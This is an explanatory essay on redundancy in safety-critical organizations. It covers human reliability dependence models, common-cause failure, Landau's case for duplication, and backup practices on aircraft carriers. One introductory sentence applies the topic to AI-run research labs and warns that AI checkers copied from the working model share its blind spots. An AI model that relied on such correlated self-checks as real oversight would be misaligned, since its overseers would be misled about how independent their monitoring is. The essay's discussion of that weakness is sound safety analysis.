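# Redundant Staff as a Safety Measure: The Dispute in Organization Theory and What It Predicts for AI-Staffed Research

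## What does it mean for people to back each other up?

Every three months, the operators of a nuclear power plant test the water supply that would cool the reactor in an emergency. Whoever runs the test must then return the main isolation valve to its normal position. If that person forgets, the emergency water may be unavailable, and nobody would find out until the next test. So the plant sends one colleague to check the valve a month later, and another the month after that. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) estimates how much two such checks help.

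The two colleagues are an example of redundancy, which means having more people or parts able to do or check a task than the task needs. Engineers build redundancy into airliners, power plants and computer networks as a safety measure, though in ordinary speech the word suggests waste. Organization theorists have disagreed for decades about how well redundancy works when it relies on people instead of parts.

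### Kinds of backup

Duplication is the simplest kind, in which two units perform the same function, as the two valve checkers do. Overlap is a looser kind, in which two units have different main jobs but share some functions, so each can partly stand in for the other. A shift supervisor who also holds an operator's license overlaps with the operators, because the supervisor could take over the controls if one of them fell ill.

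Backups also differ in what they do while nothing is wrong. The engines of an airliner all run at once, and each can carry extra load if another stops. An emergency generator and an engineer on call overnight are standby reserves, idle until they are needed. Idle reserves can break without anyone noticing. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) cites a rudder control on the Boeing 737 whose spare part moved so rarely that it could fail unnoticed and leave the aircraft with no backup for long periods.

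Two checks are independent if one checker's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. Adding a second checker doesn't guarantee this. A plant with two valve checkers has no independence if the second sees the first's signature on the form and signs underneath without looking at the valve.

Unlike a spare pump, a second inspector usually knows about the first and may work differently as a result. People can also improvise, which a standby circuit cannot do. Downer's example is the crew of Apollo 13, who patched up their crippled spacecraft with duct tape. But people are poor at watching a stable system for a rare failure. They can also introduce the same fault into machines that look independent in the design. On one three-engine Lockheed airliner, the same maintenance staff left the same seals out of every engine.

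Reliability, the chance that the task gets done, also differs from safety, the chance that no harm results. More redundancy can raise reliability and lower safety. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine, where each engine has a 1-in-10 chance of failing on any flight and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, both fail on 1 flight in 100; with four, all of them fail on only 1 in 10,000. But four engines also create twice as many chances of an explosion, so about 2.8% of flights end in disaster with two engines and about 3.9% with four. Boeing has made the same kind of argument, with very different probabilities, for giving its 777 two engines.

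If either of two operators is allowed to shut down a reactor at a sign of danger, the plant is less likely to miss a real emergency but more likely to shut down unnecessarily. Requiring both to agree makes unnecessary shutdowns less likely and missed emergencies more likely.

### The multiplication rule

Suppose each checker overlooks 1 wrongly set valve in 100. If their misses are independent, the second checker overlooks 1 in 100 of the valves that the first overlooked, so the pair misses 1 in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). A third checker would reduce this to 1 in a million. In general, if each of *n* independent checkers misses a fault with probability *p*, all of them miss it with probability *p*ⁿ.

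Downer traces the use of this idea in complex systems to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 was working out how to build a computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. Von Neumann realized that a redundant system could be more reliable than its parts, and he proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority's answer. A majority vote improves reliability less than the valve checks do, because in the valve case one alert person is enough. If three independent machines each get a yes-or-no question wrong 1 time in 100, the majority is wrong about 1 time in 3,400.

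Multiplication also lets engineers vouch for reliability that they could never observe. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that a safety-critical element of an airliner fail no more than once in a billion hours of use. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no laboratory can test a single part for that long. Engineers can instead test two redundant parts for much less time and multiply their failure probabilities to reach the required figure. This calculation assumes that the parts fail independently, which is very hard to test at such low failure rates.

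Even when the checks are independent, the rule counts only the errors that every checker misses, not how long an error lasts before someone finds it. In Swain and Guttmann's valve example, the test leaves an uncorrected error 1 time in 1,000, and each monthly check misses a wrongly set valve 5 times in 100. Both checks miss it only 1 time in 400. Yet together they cut the chance that the water is unavailable by a factor of only about 2.5, from 0.001 to 0.0004, because nobody looks at the valve for the first month and later checks cannot make the water available during that time.

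### Shared causes and the beta factor

Now suppose that the label on the valve is wrong. Both checkers read it and conclude that the valve is in the correct position, so multiplying their error rates does not give the chance that both are wrong. This is a common-mode failure, in which a single cause makes several backups fail together. Nuclear analysts usually write "common-cause failure", which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes".

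The simplest way to put a number on the problem is the beta-factor model. The analyst splits each component's failures into a fraction β that comes from shared causes and a remainder that strikes the component alone. In the form that PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page of a software manual, describes, a shared cause disables every component in the group at once. For *n* checkers the chance that all miss is then approximately

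((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ + β*p*.

The two valve checkers might each still miss 1 error in 100, but with 10% of those misses having a shared cause. Each checker then has a 0.009 chance of missing an error independently, and there is a 0.001 chance that the shared cause makes both miss it. Together they miss 0.009² + 0.001 = 0.001081 of errors, or about 1 in 925. A shared cause behind only 10% of each checker's misses therefore makes the pair's miss rate more than ten times the 1 in 10,000 expected if all their misses were independent.

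Adding more checkers barely helps. A third improves the miss rate from 1 in 925 to 1 in 999, and no number of them can do better than 1 in 1,000, because the term β*p* does not shrink as *n* grows. Halving β to 5% helps more, giving a pair that misses about 1 in 1,700. So does leaving β at 10% and halving each checker's own miss rate, which gives about 1 in 1,900. Even with β at only 1%, the pair misses about 1 in 5,000, twice the independent rate.

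The all-or-nothing assumption is crude. A misleading label might fool two of three checkers but leave the third suspicious, which would make the third worth having. Ma reports in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that risk analysts for commercial nuclear plants now mostly use the alpha-factor and multiple-Greek-letter models, which have separate parameters for causes that disable two components, three components and so on. The beta factor is still the quickest way to see why many similar checkers can be worth little more than two.

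*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapted the approach to software in plant control systems. Its definition combines a shared cause of failure with a coupling mechanism that links the components to that cause. The distinction is also useful for describing people's failures. In the valve case, the wrong label is the cause, and the coupling is both checkers' reliance on it. If the second checker traces the pipe instead, the label is still wrong, but it can mislead only the first.

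### When one person checks another

Nobody has a failure record long enough to estimate β for two colleagues. Swain and Guttmann instead estimated directly how likely the second person is to fail once the first has failed. They reduced the possibilities to five levels of dependence, each with its own formula. In the table, *p* is the chance that the second checker would miss the error if the first had no influence. The last two columns apply the formulas to checkers who each miss 1 error in 100.

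| Dependence | Chance that the second also misses | With *p* = 0.01 | Both miss about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *p* | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*) / 20 | 0.06 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*) / 7 | 0.15 | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + *p*) / 2 | 0.51 | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 1 in 100 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that all five are one formula, *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*, in which the degree of dependence *a* is 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. (THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, is the method the handbook teaches.) For two checkers, *a* is nearly equivalent to β, so the example with a 10% shared cause falls between low (5%) and moderate (14.3%) dependence.

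Analysts must use judgment to choose the level of dependence. Swain and Guttmann advise them to assume more dependence when two actions are close together in time and place, and when the people involved have similar training, status or responsibility. They illustrate the levels with a tax return. If someone adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it again in the same direction, the second sum is highly dependent on the first. Adding from the bottom up lowers the dependence, though not to zero, since a badly written 3 may look like an 8 both times. Waiting a day makes the arithmetic practically independent, but if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, the taxpayer will probably misread it the same way the next day. A hired firm can catch arithmetic errors, but if the customer gives it a believable false record of expenses, the firm will use it to prepare the return.

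Swain and Guttmann call full independence between a worker and a checker "most unusual". Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, applied the levels of dependence to a control-room crew dealing with a small leak of reactor coolant. They rated dependence as high between the two operators and low to moderate between the operators and their supervisor. By the formula for high dependence, the second operator catches only about half of what the first one misses. The supervisor, who has a different role, should catch more.

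For three or more checkers, the handbook's method and the beta-factor model give different results. For simplicity, Swain and Guttmann let each action depend only on the one immediately before it. Three checkers in a row with low dependence would then all miss about 1 error in 28,000, whereas the beta-factor example levelled off at 1 in 1,000. Swain and Guttmann concede that the simplification is "not entirely valid". It makes checkers look much more reliable than they are when the problem is a wrong label, which misleads the third checker as easily as the second. They also tell analysts to be suspicious of very small results. Two tasks that each fail 3 times in 1,000 would, if independent, both fail 9 times in a million, which they call "an unbelievably low figure for most human actions".

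Swain and Guttmann chose these numbers for plausibility. They rejected a logarithmic scale because it made joint errors look too rare, and evenly spaced levels because even low dependence would then have made the second person fail a quarter of the time. They described the values they settled on as interim and asked for data. They left out negative dependence, in which one person's failure makes the other's less likely. This might happen between rivals, but they reasoned that plant crews normally cooperate. Their chapter on dependence deals mainly with successive tasks by one person, so applying the formulas to a second person takes them somewhat beyond their main use.

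Analysts have nonetheless used the equations unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate *a* from experiments in which student operators raised the power of a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from about 20% to 100%, all well above the handbook's "low" level. This evidence is thin, because each pair rests on 12 to 16 trials, with only one or two in which both actions failed, and Yang and Park had to borrow the basic error rate from another method. Their table also contains no pairs without a joint failure, and such pairs would have lowered the figures. Finally, the students were repeating their own mistakes, not checking a colleague. The formulas are best used as a disciplined way to think about how dependent two people are, not as a measure of it.

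### Who disagrees with whom

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that public organizations should use duplication and overlap as engineers do, to make a reliable whole out of unreliable parts. Researchers such as Gene Rochlin and Todd La Porte later studied high-reliability organizations, which run a hazardous technology with very few serious failures over a long period, and counted redundancy among the reasons for their success. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued, by contrast, that in complex systems where one step follows another too fast for anyone to intervene, added safety devices create new and unforeseen ways to fail. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, extended the criticism to people, who may slacken when they believe a colleague will catch the error, or take bigger risks because backups make them feel safe. None of them disputes the multiplication rule, but they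 disagree about how often real organizations meet its conditions and what else changes when they add people. The dispute now matters for laboratories where AI systems do much of the research and checking. Such a laboratory can add a checker with only some extra computing time, but the new checker may be a copy of the model that did the work, with the same training and blind spots.

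## Why did Martin Landau defend duplication and overlap?

Martin Landau was on a flight in the 1960s when the pilot announced a mechanical failure shortly after takeoff and headed for the nearest airport. The plane landed safely, and the pilot later told Landau that something had gone wrong with the rudder but that other features of the aircraft had let him compensate.

Landau opened *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) with this story. He wrote that an airliner is "a very redundant system" and that its redundancy makes it both reliable and adaptable. He set out to show that most public administrators of the time were wrong to regard duplication in government as waste.

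### One agency for each job

American reformers had been trying to remove duplication from government since the start of the twentieth century. Chisholm (1992), in *Coordination Without Hierarchy*, describes repeated reorganizations, from the Keep Commission of 1904–09 to a presidential project that ended in 1980. Most tried to merge agencies with similar work or put them under one authority. In the 1960s Defense Secretary Robert McNamara introduced a planning and budgeting system at the Pentagon. According to Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, one of its aims was to eliminate redundancy.

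The reformers opposed duplication because two agencies doing the same job need two sets of managers, may make conflicting plans, and can blame each other when something goes wrong. California's state assembly later voted 65 to 0 to consolidate public transport in Los Angeles, after the bill's sponsor complained of duplicated effort and a lack of accountability.

Landau objected that a streamlined organization works only if every part of it works. The reformers wanted units that were "wholly compatible, precisely connected, fully determined, and, therefore, perfectly reliable". People in real offices make mistakes, and without backups a single mistake can spoil the result. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, an essay that reprints parts of Landau's article, gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each of which goes right 99% of the time. The whole process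 goes right only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

If every step has a second unit that can do the job when the first fails, and the two fail independently, a step fails only 1 time in 10,000. Doubling the number of units therefore cuts the failure rate of the whole process from 63% to 1%. Even if 10% of each unit's failures have a cause that disables both, the process fails only about 10% of the time.

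### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Landau took the theory behind this argument from von Neumann's work on unreliable vacuum tubes. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956, von Neumann (1952) asked how reliable a machine can be if every part sometimes fails. The simple arithmetic of majority voting assumes that the votes are counted correctly, but von Neumann allowed the vote counter to fail as well.

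Suppose that three copies of a machine each give a wrong answer with probability η, and that the device that takes the majority errs with probability ε. If all these errors are independent, the final answer is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The term 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time and the vote counter 1% of the time, the system is wrong about 3.7% of the time, far less often than a single copy. But if each copy is also wrong only 1% of the time, the system is wrong 1.03% of the time, slightly more often than a single copy, and nearly all of its errors come from the vote counter. A machine whose answer comes from a single final part can't be more reliable than that part.

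Von Neumann avoided this limit by sending each message over a bundle of many parallel lines, so that no answer depended on a single part. He called this design multiplexing. The message is a yes if at least 93% of the lines are active and a no if at most 7% are, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each operation, further components push the bundle back toward all lines active or none, which keeps small errors from building up.

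The design needs very large bundles. If each component fails 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions about 3% of the time, which is worse than one component alone. With 2,000 lines the figure falls to about 0.3%, and with 10,000 to roughly 2 in 10 billion. If the components fail more than about 1.07% of the time, enlarging the bundle cannot bring the risk of malfunction below a fixed level. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need about 14,000 copies of everything to run for eight hours between errors. He judged this impractical with the technology of the day, though not unreasonable for the nerve cells of a brain.

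Landau was more optimistic, arguing that reliability grows geometrically while redundancy grows only arithmetically, so the costs "may then be quite manageable". Reliability does grow that fast once the bundle is large enough, since each additional 1,000 lines cuts malfunctions about tenfold. But von Neumann's proof calls for 14,000 copies, so it does not show that the costs are manageable. Organizations often have an easier task than von Neumann's machine, because one alert person may be enough to catch an error. When staff send up conflicting reports, however, a manager has to choose between them and becomes the single final part on which the result depends.

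The proof also assumes that parts fail independently. Von Neumann assumed this for simplicity and wrote that letting failures depend on one another would be "a good deal more realistic". Dependent failures are at least as realistic an assumption for offices whose staff share the same training, rules and superiors.

### Detecting errors and adapting to them

Besides reliability, Landau argued that an organization with the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors. A household with one clock has no way to tell that the clock is slow. If it has two clocks and they disagree, at least one must be wrong, and a third can help show which. Acquisition Talk applies the point to rocket launches. The US Department of Defense was paying over $400 million for an average launch before SpaceX entered the market and showed that a launch to low orbit could cost less than $100 million.

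For the same reason, Landau wanted governments to try competing policies at the same time. In a passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, he wrote that any plan becomes an experiment once someone puts it into effect. An experiment needs a comparison, so agencies should follow rival strategies "both simultaneously and separately". A management that commits to one program too early has nothing to compare the result with, though it may believe it is saving money.

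Duplicate agencies can reveal an error only if they work separately and differ enough to disagree. If both rely on the same wrong forecast, their agreement may make people more confident in the mistake.

Landau's argument about adaptability depends more on overlap. The pilot in his story steered with parts of the aircraft that had other main jobs but could also help to steer it, not with a second rudder. An exact duplicate protects against one part breaking down, but if conditions change so that the part no longer suits its task, the duplicate won't either. Overlapping units differ from one another, so one of them may be able to handle a situation nobody planned for. An organization in which every unit has exactly one function lacks this reserve.

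Landau found the best examples in living things. He quoted von Neumann's remark that organisms can "diagnose errors as they occur", adjust to limit the damage, and then repair or shut off the faulty part. This part of his case rests on analogy, because von Neumann's theorem covers many copies of the same component, not components with different jobs that stand in for one another. Only evidence could show whether government agencies would help each other as the parts of an organism do, or fight over territory.

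### Buses, trains and rival planners

Jonathan Bendor, another political scientist, looked for that evidence by comparing three places in *Parallel Systems* (1985). His research was part of *Redundancy in Public Transit*, a study that Chisholm coauthored and the US Urban Mass Transportation Administration commissioned. Bendor expected rival planners to search harder for alternatives, and overlapping transit services to keep running through more kinds of disruption.

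In the San Francisco Bay Area, separate agencies ran the buses and the rapid rail system. Two long strikes stopped the buses, while mechanical problems and labor disputes disrupted the trains. The two agencies together were more reliable than either alone because they were almost completely independent, so problems at one did not spread to the other. A single agency with a single workforce might have lost both services in one strike.

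The 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake tested the same region more severely. According to Access Magazine's *Redundancy the Lesson from the Loma Prieta Earthquake*, drivers could use other bridges in place of the Bay Bridge, and many commuters switched to the rail tube under the bay. The tube had a great deal of unused capacity, which an accountant could have called waste before the earthquake.

Washington, D.C., where one agency ran both buses and trains, did not fit the theory as well. It performed more reliably than Bendor expected, largely because its engineers had chosen conservative technology. Better parts can therefore partly substitute for extra parts. But the merger hurt the bus system, because managers concentrated on finishing the rail system and neglected the aging buses for years. The study found no clear evidence that the merger itself saved money, although cutting bus routes that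 ran parallel to the rail lines saved several million dollars a year.

In Minneapolis–St. Paul, two regional agencies promoted rival transit plans. Their dispute drew public attention to the main choices and gave the state legislature time to study them. The final design was one neither agency had imagined at the start, which is close to what Landau hoped competing strategies would produce. The rivalry also turned personal, and the study recommended formal procedural rules to contain such quarrels.

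Three cases cannot settle the matter, because the cities differed in much more than the number of their agencies. But they do show that duplication can work in government when the units are truly separate, and they cast doubt on the assumption that merging agencies must save money. The critics still had a point about cost. A newspaper article that Chisholm quotes described the Bay Area's operators as 17 "transit baronies" that fought over passengers and wasted money on a huge scale.

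### More than one way to be redundant

Landau mostly treated redundancy as one thing. Allan Lerner's *There Is More Than One Way to Be Redundant* (1986) compared different ways to design it, and researchers studying aircraft carriers soon drew on both Landau and Lerner. Blanken and Lepore later built a typology for military planners based on whether the units are alike and whether the commander needs every unit's work or only the best result.

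| | Commander needs only the best result | Commander uses the work of all |
|---|---|---|
| **Identical units** | True redundancy: parallel communication lines, any one of which can deliver the message | Expanded capacity: more armored divisions of the same kind |
| **Different units** | Mission overlap: bombers, submarines and land-based missiles that can each deliver a nuclear strike | Portfolio diversification: fighter planes and anti-aircraft guns that defend the same cities |

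Only the middle column describes backups in the strict sense. The United States increased its armored divisions from 5 to 16 during the Second World War because it needed them all to fight, so few were spare. The two kinds of backup also protect against different things. If two identical radios share a design fault, both may fail on the same day, whereas a fault that grounds the bombers is unlikely to disable the submarines.

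Some duplication serves only the units involved. In the 1950s the US Air Force developed the Thor and the Army developed the Jupiter, two medium-range missiles that one general called "about as alike as the Ford and the Chevrolet". Blanken and Lepore attribute such programs to bureaucracies that want to grow.

Doran (2011), in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, makes a similar point about civilian programs. In 2011 the US government had 82 programs to ensure teacher quality and 47 for employment and job training. Doran argues that this redundancy arose because congressional committees have overlapping responsibilities and each wants its own programs, not because Congress was trying to make government more reliable. He suggests encouraging competition when Congress designs programs and limiting it when agencies carry them out. That would preserve some of Landau's rivalry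 between ideas but give up the comparison between policies in operation that Landau thought necessary for finding errors.

### Two errors at the launch pad

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its seven crew members. NASA was wrong to approve the launch. The opposite error would be to hold back a shuttle that was safe to fly. Heimann's *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993) extended Landau's theory to cover both errors and applied it to NASA before and after the accident.

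As with the two operators who can shut down a reactor, an extra reviewer can reduce one kind of error and increase the other. Suppose a reviewer approves 10% of unsafe launches and blocks 10% of safe ones, and NASA adds a second reviewer who is equally reliable and independent of the first. The effect depends on how NASA combines their decisions.

If two reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of each other, and both must approve a launch, an unsafe launch goes ahead only when both are wrong, which happens 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). But both approve a safe launch only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they wrongly block 19% of safe launches. Engineers call this a serial arrangement because approval has to pass through one reviewer after the other. In a parallel arrangement, either reviewer can approve the launch alone, so 19% of unsafe launches go ahead and 1% of safe launches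 are blocked.

| Rule for approval | Unsafe launches approved | Safe launches blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two must approve | 1% | 19% |
| Either of two may approve | 19% | 1% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Four reviewers in two pairs; both members of either pair must approve | 2.0% | 3.6% |

Landau's airliner is rightly a parallel system, because the danger was losing control of the steering and any working part could help. In a launch decision, however, the dangerous error is approving an unsafe launch. A second NASA official who can approve a launch alone is a backup in Landau's sense, but adding one nearly doubles the share of unsafe launches that go ahead.

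The best arrangement depends on how often launches are unsafe and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed launches are unsafe. A single reviewer approves 5 of the unsafe launches and blocks 95 of the safe ones. If two reviewers must both approve a launch, they approve on average half an unsafe launch and block about 180 safe ones. The second reviewer prevents 4.5 unsafe launches but causes about 85 more unnecessary delays, or 19 for each unsafe launch prevented. That is probably worthwhile if a disaster would kill a crew, but not if the worst outcome is a failed test that the engineers can repeat. Managers also feel the effects of every delay immediately, while an unsafe approval may do no visible harm for years, so they may be tempted to loosen the rule.

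The last two rows of the table show that more reviewers can reduce both errors, but only if they judge independently. If the second reviewer always copies the first, every figure goes back to 10%. At the "high" level of dependence in Swain and Guttmann's handbook, two reviewers who must both approve let through 5.5% of unsafe launches and block 14.5% of safe ones. The second reviewer is still worth having, but helps much less than the calculation for independent reviewers suggests.

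### Units with aims of their own

All these calculations treat a unit's error rate as fixed, but an agency, unlike an aircraft engine, might work less hard when another agency has the same task. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) models a political leader choosing how many agencies will handle a task. Each agency has its own policy preferences and may choose which policy to pursue or how much effort to make.

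In this model, redundancy can help the leader when the agencies want something different from what the leader wants. Intuitively, a single agency with its own agenda leaves the leader no alternative, while a rival agency gives the leader another result to use. This political reason for duplication is separate from Landau's, since a leader might want two agencies even if neither ever made an honest mistake.

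The benefit shrinks if even one agency already wants roughly what the leader wants. Several agencies can then do worse than one, because each wants the task done but would rather another agency did the work.

A simple example, much cruder than Ting's model, shows how. Suppose an agency values success at 10 and counts the effort of working on the task as a loss of 5. It succeeds 90% of the time if it works and never if it doesn't. On its own it will choose to work, because the expected gain of 9 exceeds the loss of 5. Now add an identical agency, and suppose both benefit if either succeeds. If one were certain to work, the other would stay idle, because its work would raise the chance of success only from 90% to 99%, a gain worth 0.9 against a loss of 5.

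The best outcome the two agencies can settle on is for one to work and the other to do nothing, which is no more reliable than having one agency and wastes the second. If they cannot agree on who will work, each may end up working only about half the time, because at that rate each does equally well by working or staying idle. Each then fails about 56% of the time and both fail about 31% of the time, so the task succeeds about 69% of the time, compared with 90% with one agency.

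The agencies in this example fail independently, so no shared cause explains their failures. The multiplication rule still holds, but adding the second agency raises each agency's failure rate from 10% to 56%. Scott Sagan's later argument about shirking among guards at dangerous facilities relies on the same incentive.

Ting also found that duplication can be unnecessary if the leader can take the task away from an agency. The threat of losing its role can then discipline a single agency without the expense of a rival. A leader who cannot credibly make that threat, perhaps because nobody else knows how to do the work, has more reason to keep a second agency.

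## What did high-reliability researchers find on ships and in control rooms?

Landau argued mainly from machines, living things and public agencies. In the mid-1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, went to observe how people who run hazardous technology back each other up. Its founders were Todd La Porte, a political scientist and former US Marine attack pilot; Gene Rochlin, who had trained as a physicist; and Karlene Roberts, a professor of organizational behavior.

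High-reliability researchers started by asking why a few organizations running complex systems with little slack seemed to do far better than Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) had predicted. The book had argued that such organizations would sooner or later have a serious accident.

### Learning jobs at sea

The group chose three organizations: the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system, the Pacific Gas and Electric Company's grid operations, and flight operations on two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the USS Enterprise and the USS Carl Vinson. It later added the power company's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

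Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use at first, because a researcher has to know the basics of a job before asking good questions about it. The group relied on long observation instead. Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, describes how three senior researchers followed the two carriers over three years, going to sea for five to ten days at a time. They spread out to reduce individual bias. One might work on the flight deck while another watched the bridge and the third learned to launch and recover aircraft from the tower. They published little else about their methods, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how they weighed what they saw.

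Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, gave a detailed early account of the carriers, which they considered the most extreme of the three cases. A carrier's crew lands aircraft on a short, moving deck, close to fuel and live bombs, whereas air traffic controllers keep aircraft miles apart. Many of the crew are about 20 years old, and almost all leave within about 40 months, while controllers tend to stay in their jobs. Even parking the aircraft takes skill. One of the researchers tried it on the crew's scale model of the deck and jammed it so badly that clearing the real deck would have required pushing an aircraft into the sea.

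### Three kinds of redundancy

Rochlin and colleagues found three kinds of redundancy on the carriers. Technical redundancy is backup equipment, such as a second computer or radar antenna. Supply redundancy means carrying extra aircraft and spare parts so that the ship can keep fighting when some are lost or under repair. Like the extra engines on Downer's four-engine airplane, the extra aircraft make the mission more reliable but also more dangerous, because they crowd the deck where the crew works.

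Decision redundancy interested the researchers most. It covers both cross-checks on individual decisions and ways to carry on if a whole management unit fails.

During a landing, almost everyone involved talks and listens on several channels at once. The researchers, who at first heard this as meaningless chatter, came to see that experienced crew members listened for departures from the routine rather than following every word, and reacted to them almost instantly. With many people listening from different parts of the ship, someone was likely to notice a mistake before it did harm. Roberts reports that the carriers used 20 different communication devices, from radios to telephones that need no outside power. This checking takes few extra resources, because the listeners are already there doing related jobs.

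La Porte and Paula Consolini described a similar habit among air traffic controllers in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991). When one controller's traffic became very heavy, colleagues gathered around to help watch for trouble. The extra checkers arrived when an error was most likely and could return to other work when the traffic thinned out. But they were looking at the same screen as the controller, so if the radar failed to show an aircraft, they could all miss it.

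### Spare capacity without spare people

A ship has too little room for a second crew, so the Navy must get much of its redundancy from people who already have other jobs. Rochlin and colleagues used two ideas from Lerner to explain how.

The first, "stressing the survivor", is to run each unit below its capacity so that the others can absorb its work if it fails. The researchers noticed this on the bridge during a drill with simulated casualties. If *n* equal units share the work and any one of them might fail, each can normally carry at most (*n* − 1)/*n* of its full load. Two units can run at only 50%, but five can run at 80%, or at 60% if they must be able to survive two failures. Managers who want to save money can use up this reserve without noticing any harm until a unit fails.

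The second idea is a reserve of people who know several jobs and can form a "shadow" unit when needed. Carriers relied more on this method. Most officers and a fair proportion of the senior enlisted sailors knew several tasks besides their own and could perform them in an emergency.

The Combat Direction Center shows how such a reserve works. It is a single, vulnerable room where relatively junior officers make crucial decisions about fighting the ship. No other room on the carrier duplicates it, but each of its tasks has a backup somewhere. For example, fighter aircraft can take directions from the carrier, a radar plane or another ship in the group. Even in calm periods, several people were "just watching" the center's work, some from other locations.

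Backup staff who work in different places protect against a fire or a missile hit better than a second person in the same room would. But the people in a shadow reserve have their own jobs, so they can't serve as backup in an emergency that keeps them busy with those jobs.

### A million settings

When an aircraft lands on a carrier, a hook on its tail catches one of the steel cables across the deck. Machinery below, which the Navy calls arresting-gear engines, absorbs the force. Before each landing, the crew must set four of these engines for the aircraft's weight and speed. If they set the engines for too heavy an aircraft, the hook can be pulled out, and if they set them for one that is too light, the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck into the sea. Smaller errors may only damage the cable or the aircraft.

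Separate teams in different compartments set the four engines by hand, so a slip by one team affects only one engine. As many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening on the channel, and both the control tower and the landing signal officer on the flight deck repeat the settings. Only an error in the tower, such as mistaking a heavy aircraft for a light one, could make all four settings wrong at once. The tower has further cross-checks to prevent this common-mode failure.

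In April 1987, while the researchers were aboard, the Enterprise made its 250,000th arrested landing. Each landing required four engine settings, so its crews had made about a million, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Experienced specialists told the researchers that perhaps six or seven serious setting errors had occurred in the US fleet over 20 years. From this, Rochlin and colleagues estimated that about one setting in a million was wrong, went uncorrected and had serious consequences.

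The estimate relies on people's memories, but it is plausible. It implies 6 or 7 million settings in 20 years, which corresponds to about 80,000 landings a year. A single ship made 8,000 to 10,000 landings in a typical deployment, so about nine deployments a year would account for them. The Enterprise's record alone could not establish such a low rate. Even if three in every million settings were fatal, a ship would have about a 5% chance of getting through a million settings without a fatal one.

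The carrier estimate of one in a million is lower than the 9 in a million that Swain and Guttmann found unbelievable for two human errors together. This is partly because the carrier has more than two people checking and the estimate leaves out errors with minor consequences.

Nobody can calculate from these figures how much the listeners contributed, because the Navy did not document errors that someone corrected in time. If the teams made a dangerous setting 1 time in 1,000, the checkers would have had to miss only 1 in 1,000 of those errors to bring the rate down to one in a million. But if the teams made a dangerous setting only 1 time in 100,000, the checkers could have missed 1 in 10 and produced the same record. Researchers could have distinguished these cases with a log of corrected settings.

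### What the redundancy depended on

Redundancy worked on the carriers alongside several other practices, including constant training. Rochlin and colleagues compared the ship to "one gigantic school", in which everyone but the most junior was both teaching and learning. The shadow reserve depends on this training because people can take over a job only if they know how to do it.

The researchers also saw the effects of reduced training when the Navy, to save money, shortened one carrier's preparation for deployment by two weeks. The crew had to finish training in the middle of a demanding ocean exercise. They succeeded, but the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. The researchers suspected that another demanding exercise had contributed to a serious accident, the grounding of the Enterprise off San Diego.

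Rotation was a more surprising condition. One junior officer told Rochlin and colleagues, "As soon as you learn 90% of your job, it's time to move on." The turnover caused confusion and wasted some hard-won skill, but the researchers thought it also did a great deal of good, because newcomers questioned established habits, veterans had to defend them, and people who moved between ships took lessons with them. It also produced officers who knew more than one job. Air traffic control and the power company, however, valued stable teams and long experience, so high reliability doesn't always require rapid rotation.

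The third condition was authority to act on a warning. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the right and the duty to suspend flight operations on seeing a danger. Superiors might criticize the decision later, but they did not punish sailors who were wrong and often publicly praised those who were right. Without this rule, many people might hear a mistake and wait for someone senior to act.

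Letting any sailor abort a landing makes landings like the launches in Heimann's analysis that need every reviewer's approval, and it again causes more unnecessary interruptions. A carrier can usually tolerate them, as Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. A sailor can only abort a landing, and an aircraft that stays in the air over a nearly empty sea is almost always safe. Giving everyone the power to stop works best where stopping is safe. It is less safe at a busy airport, where pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on another runway.

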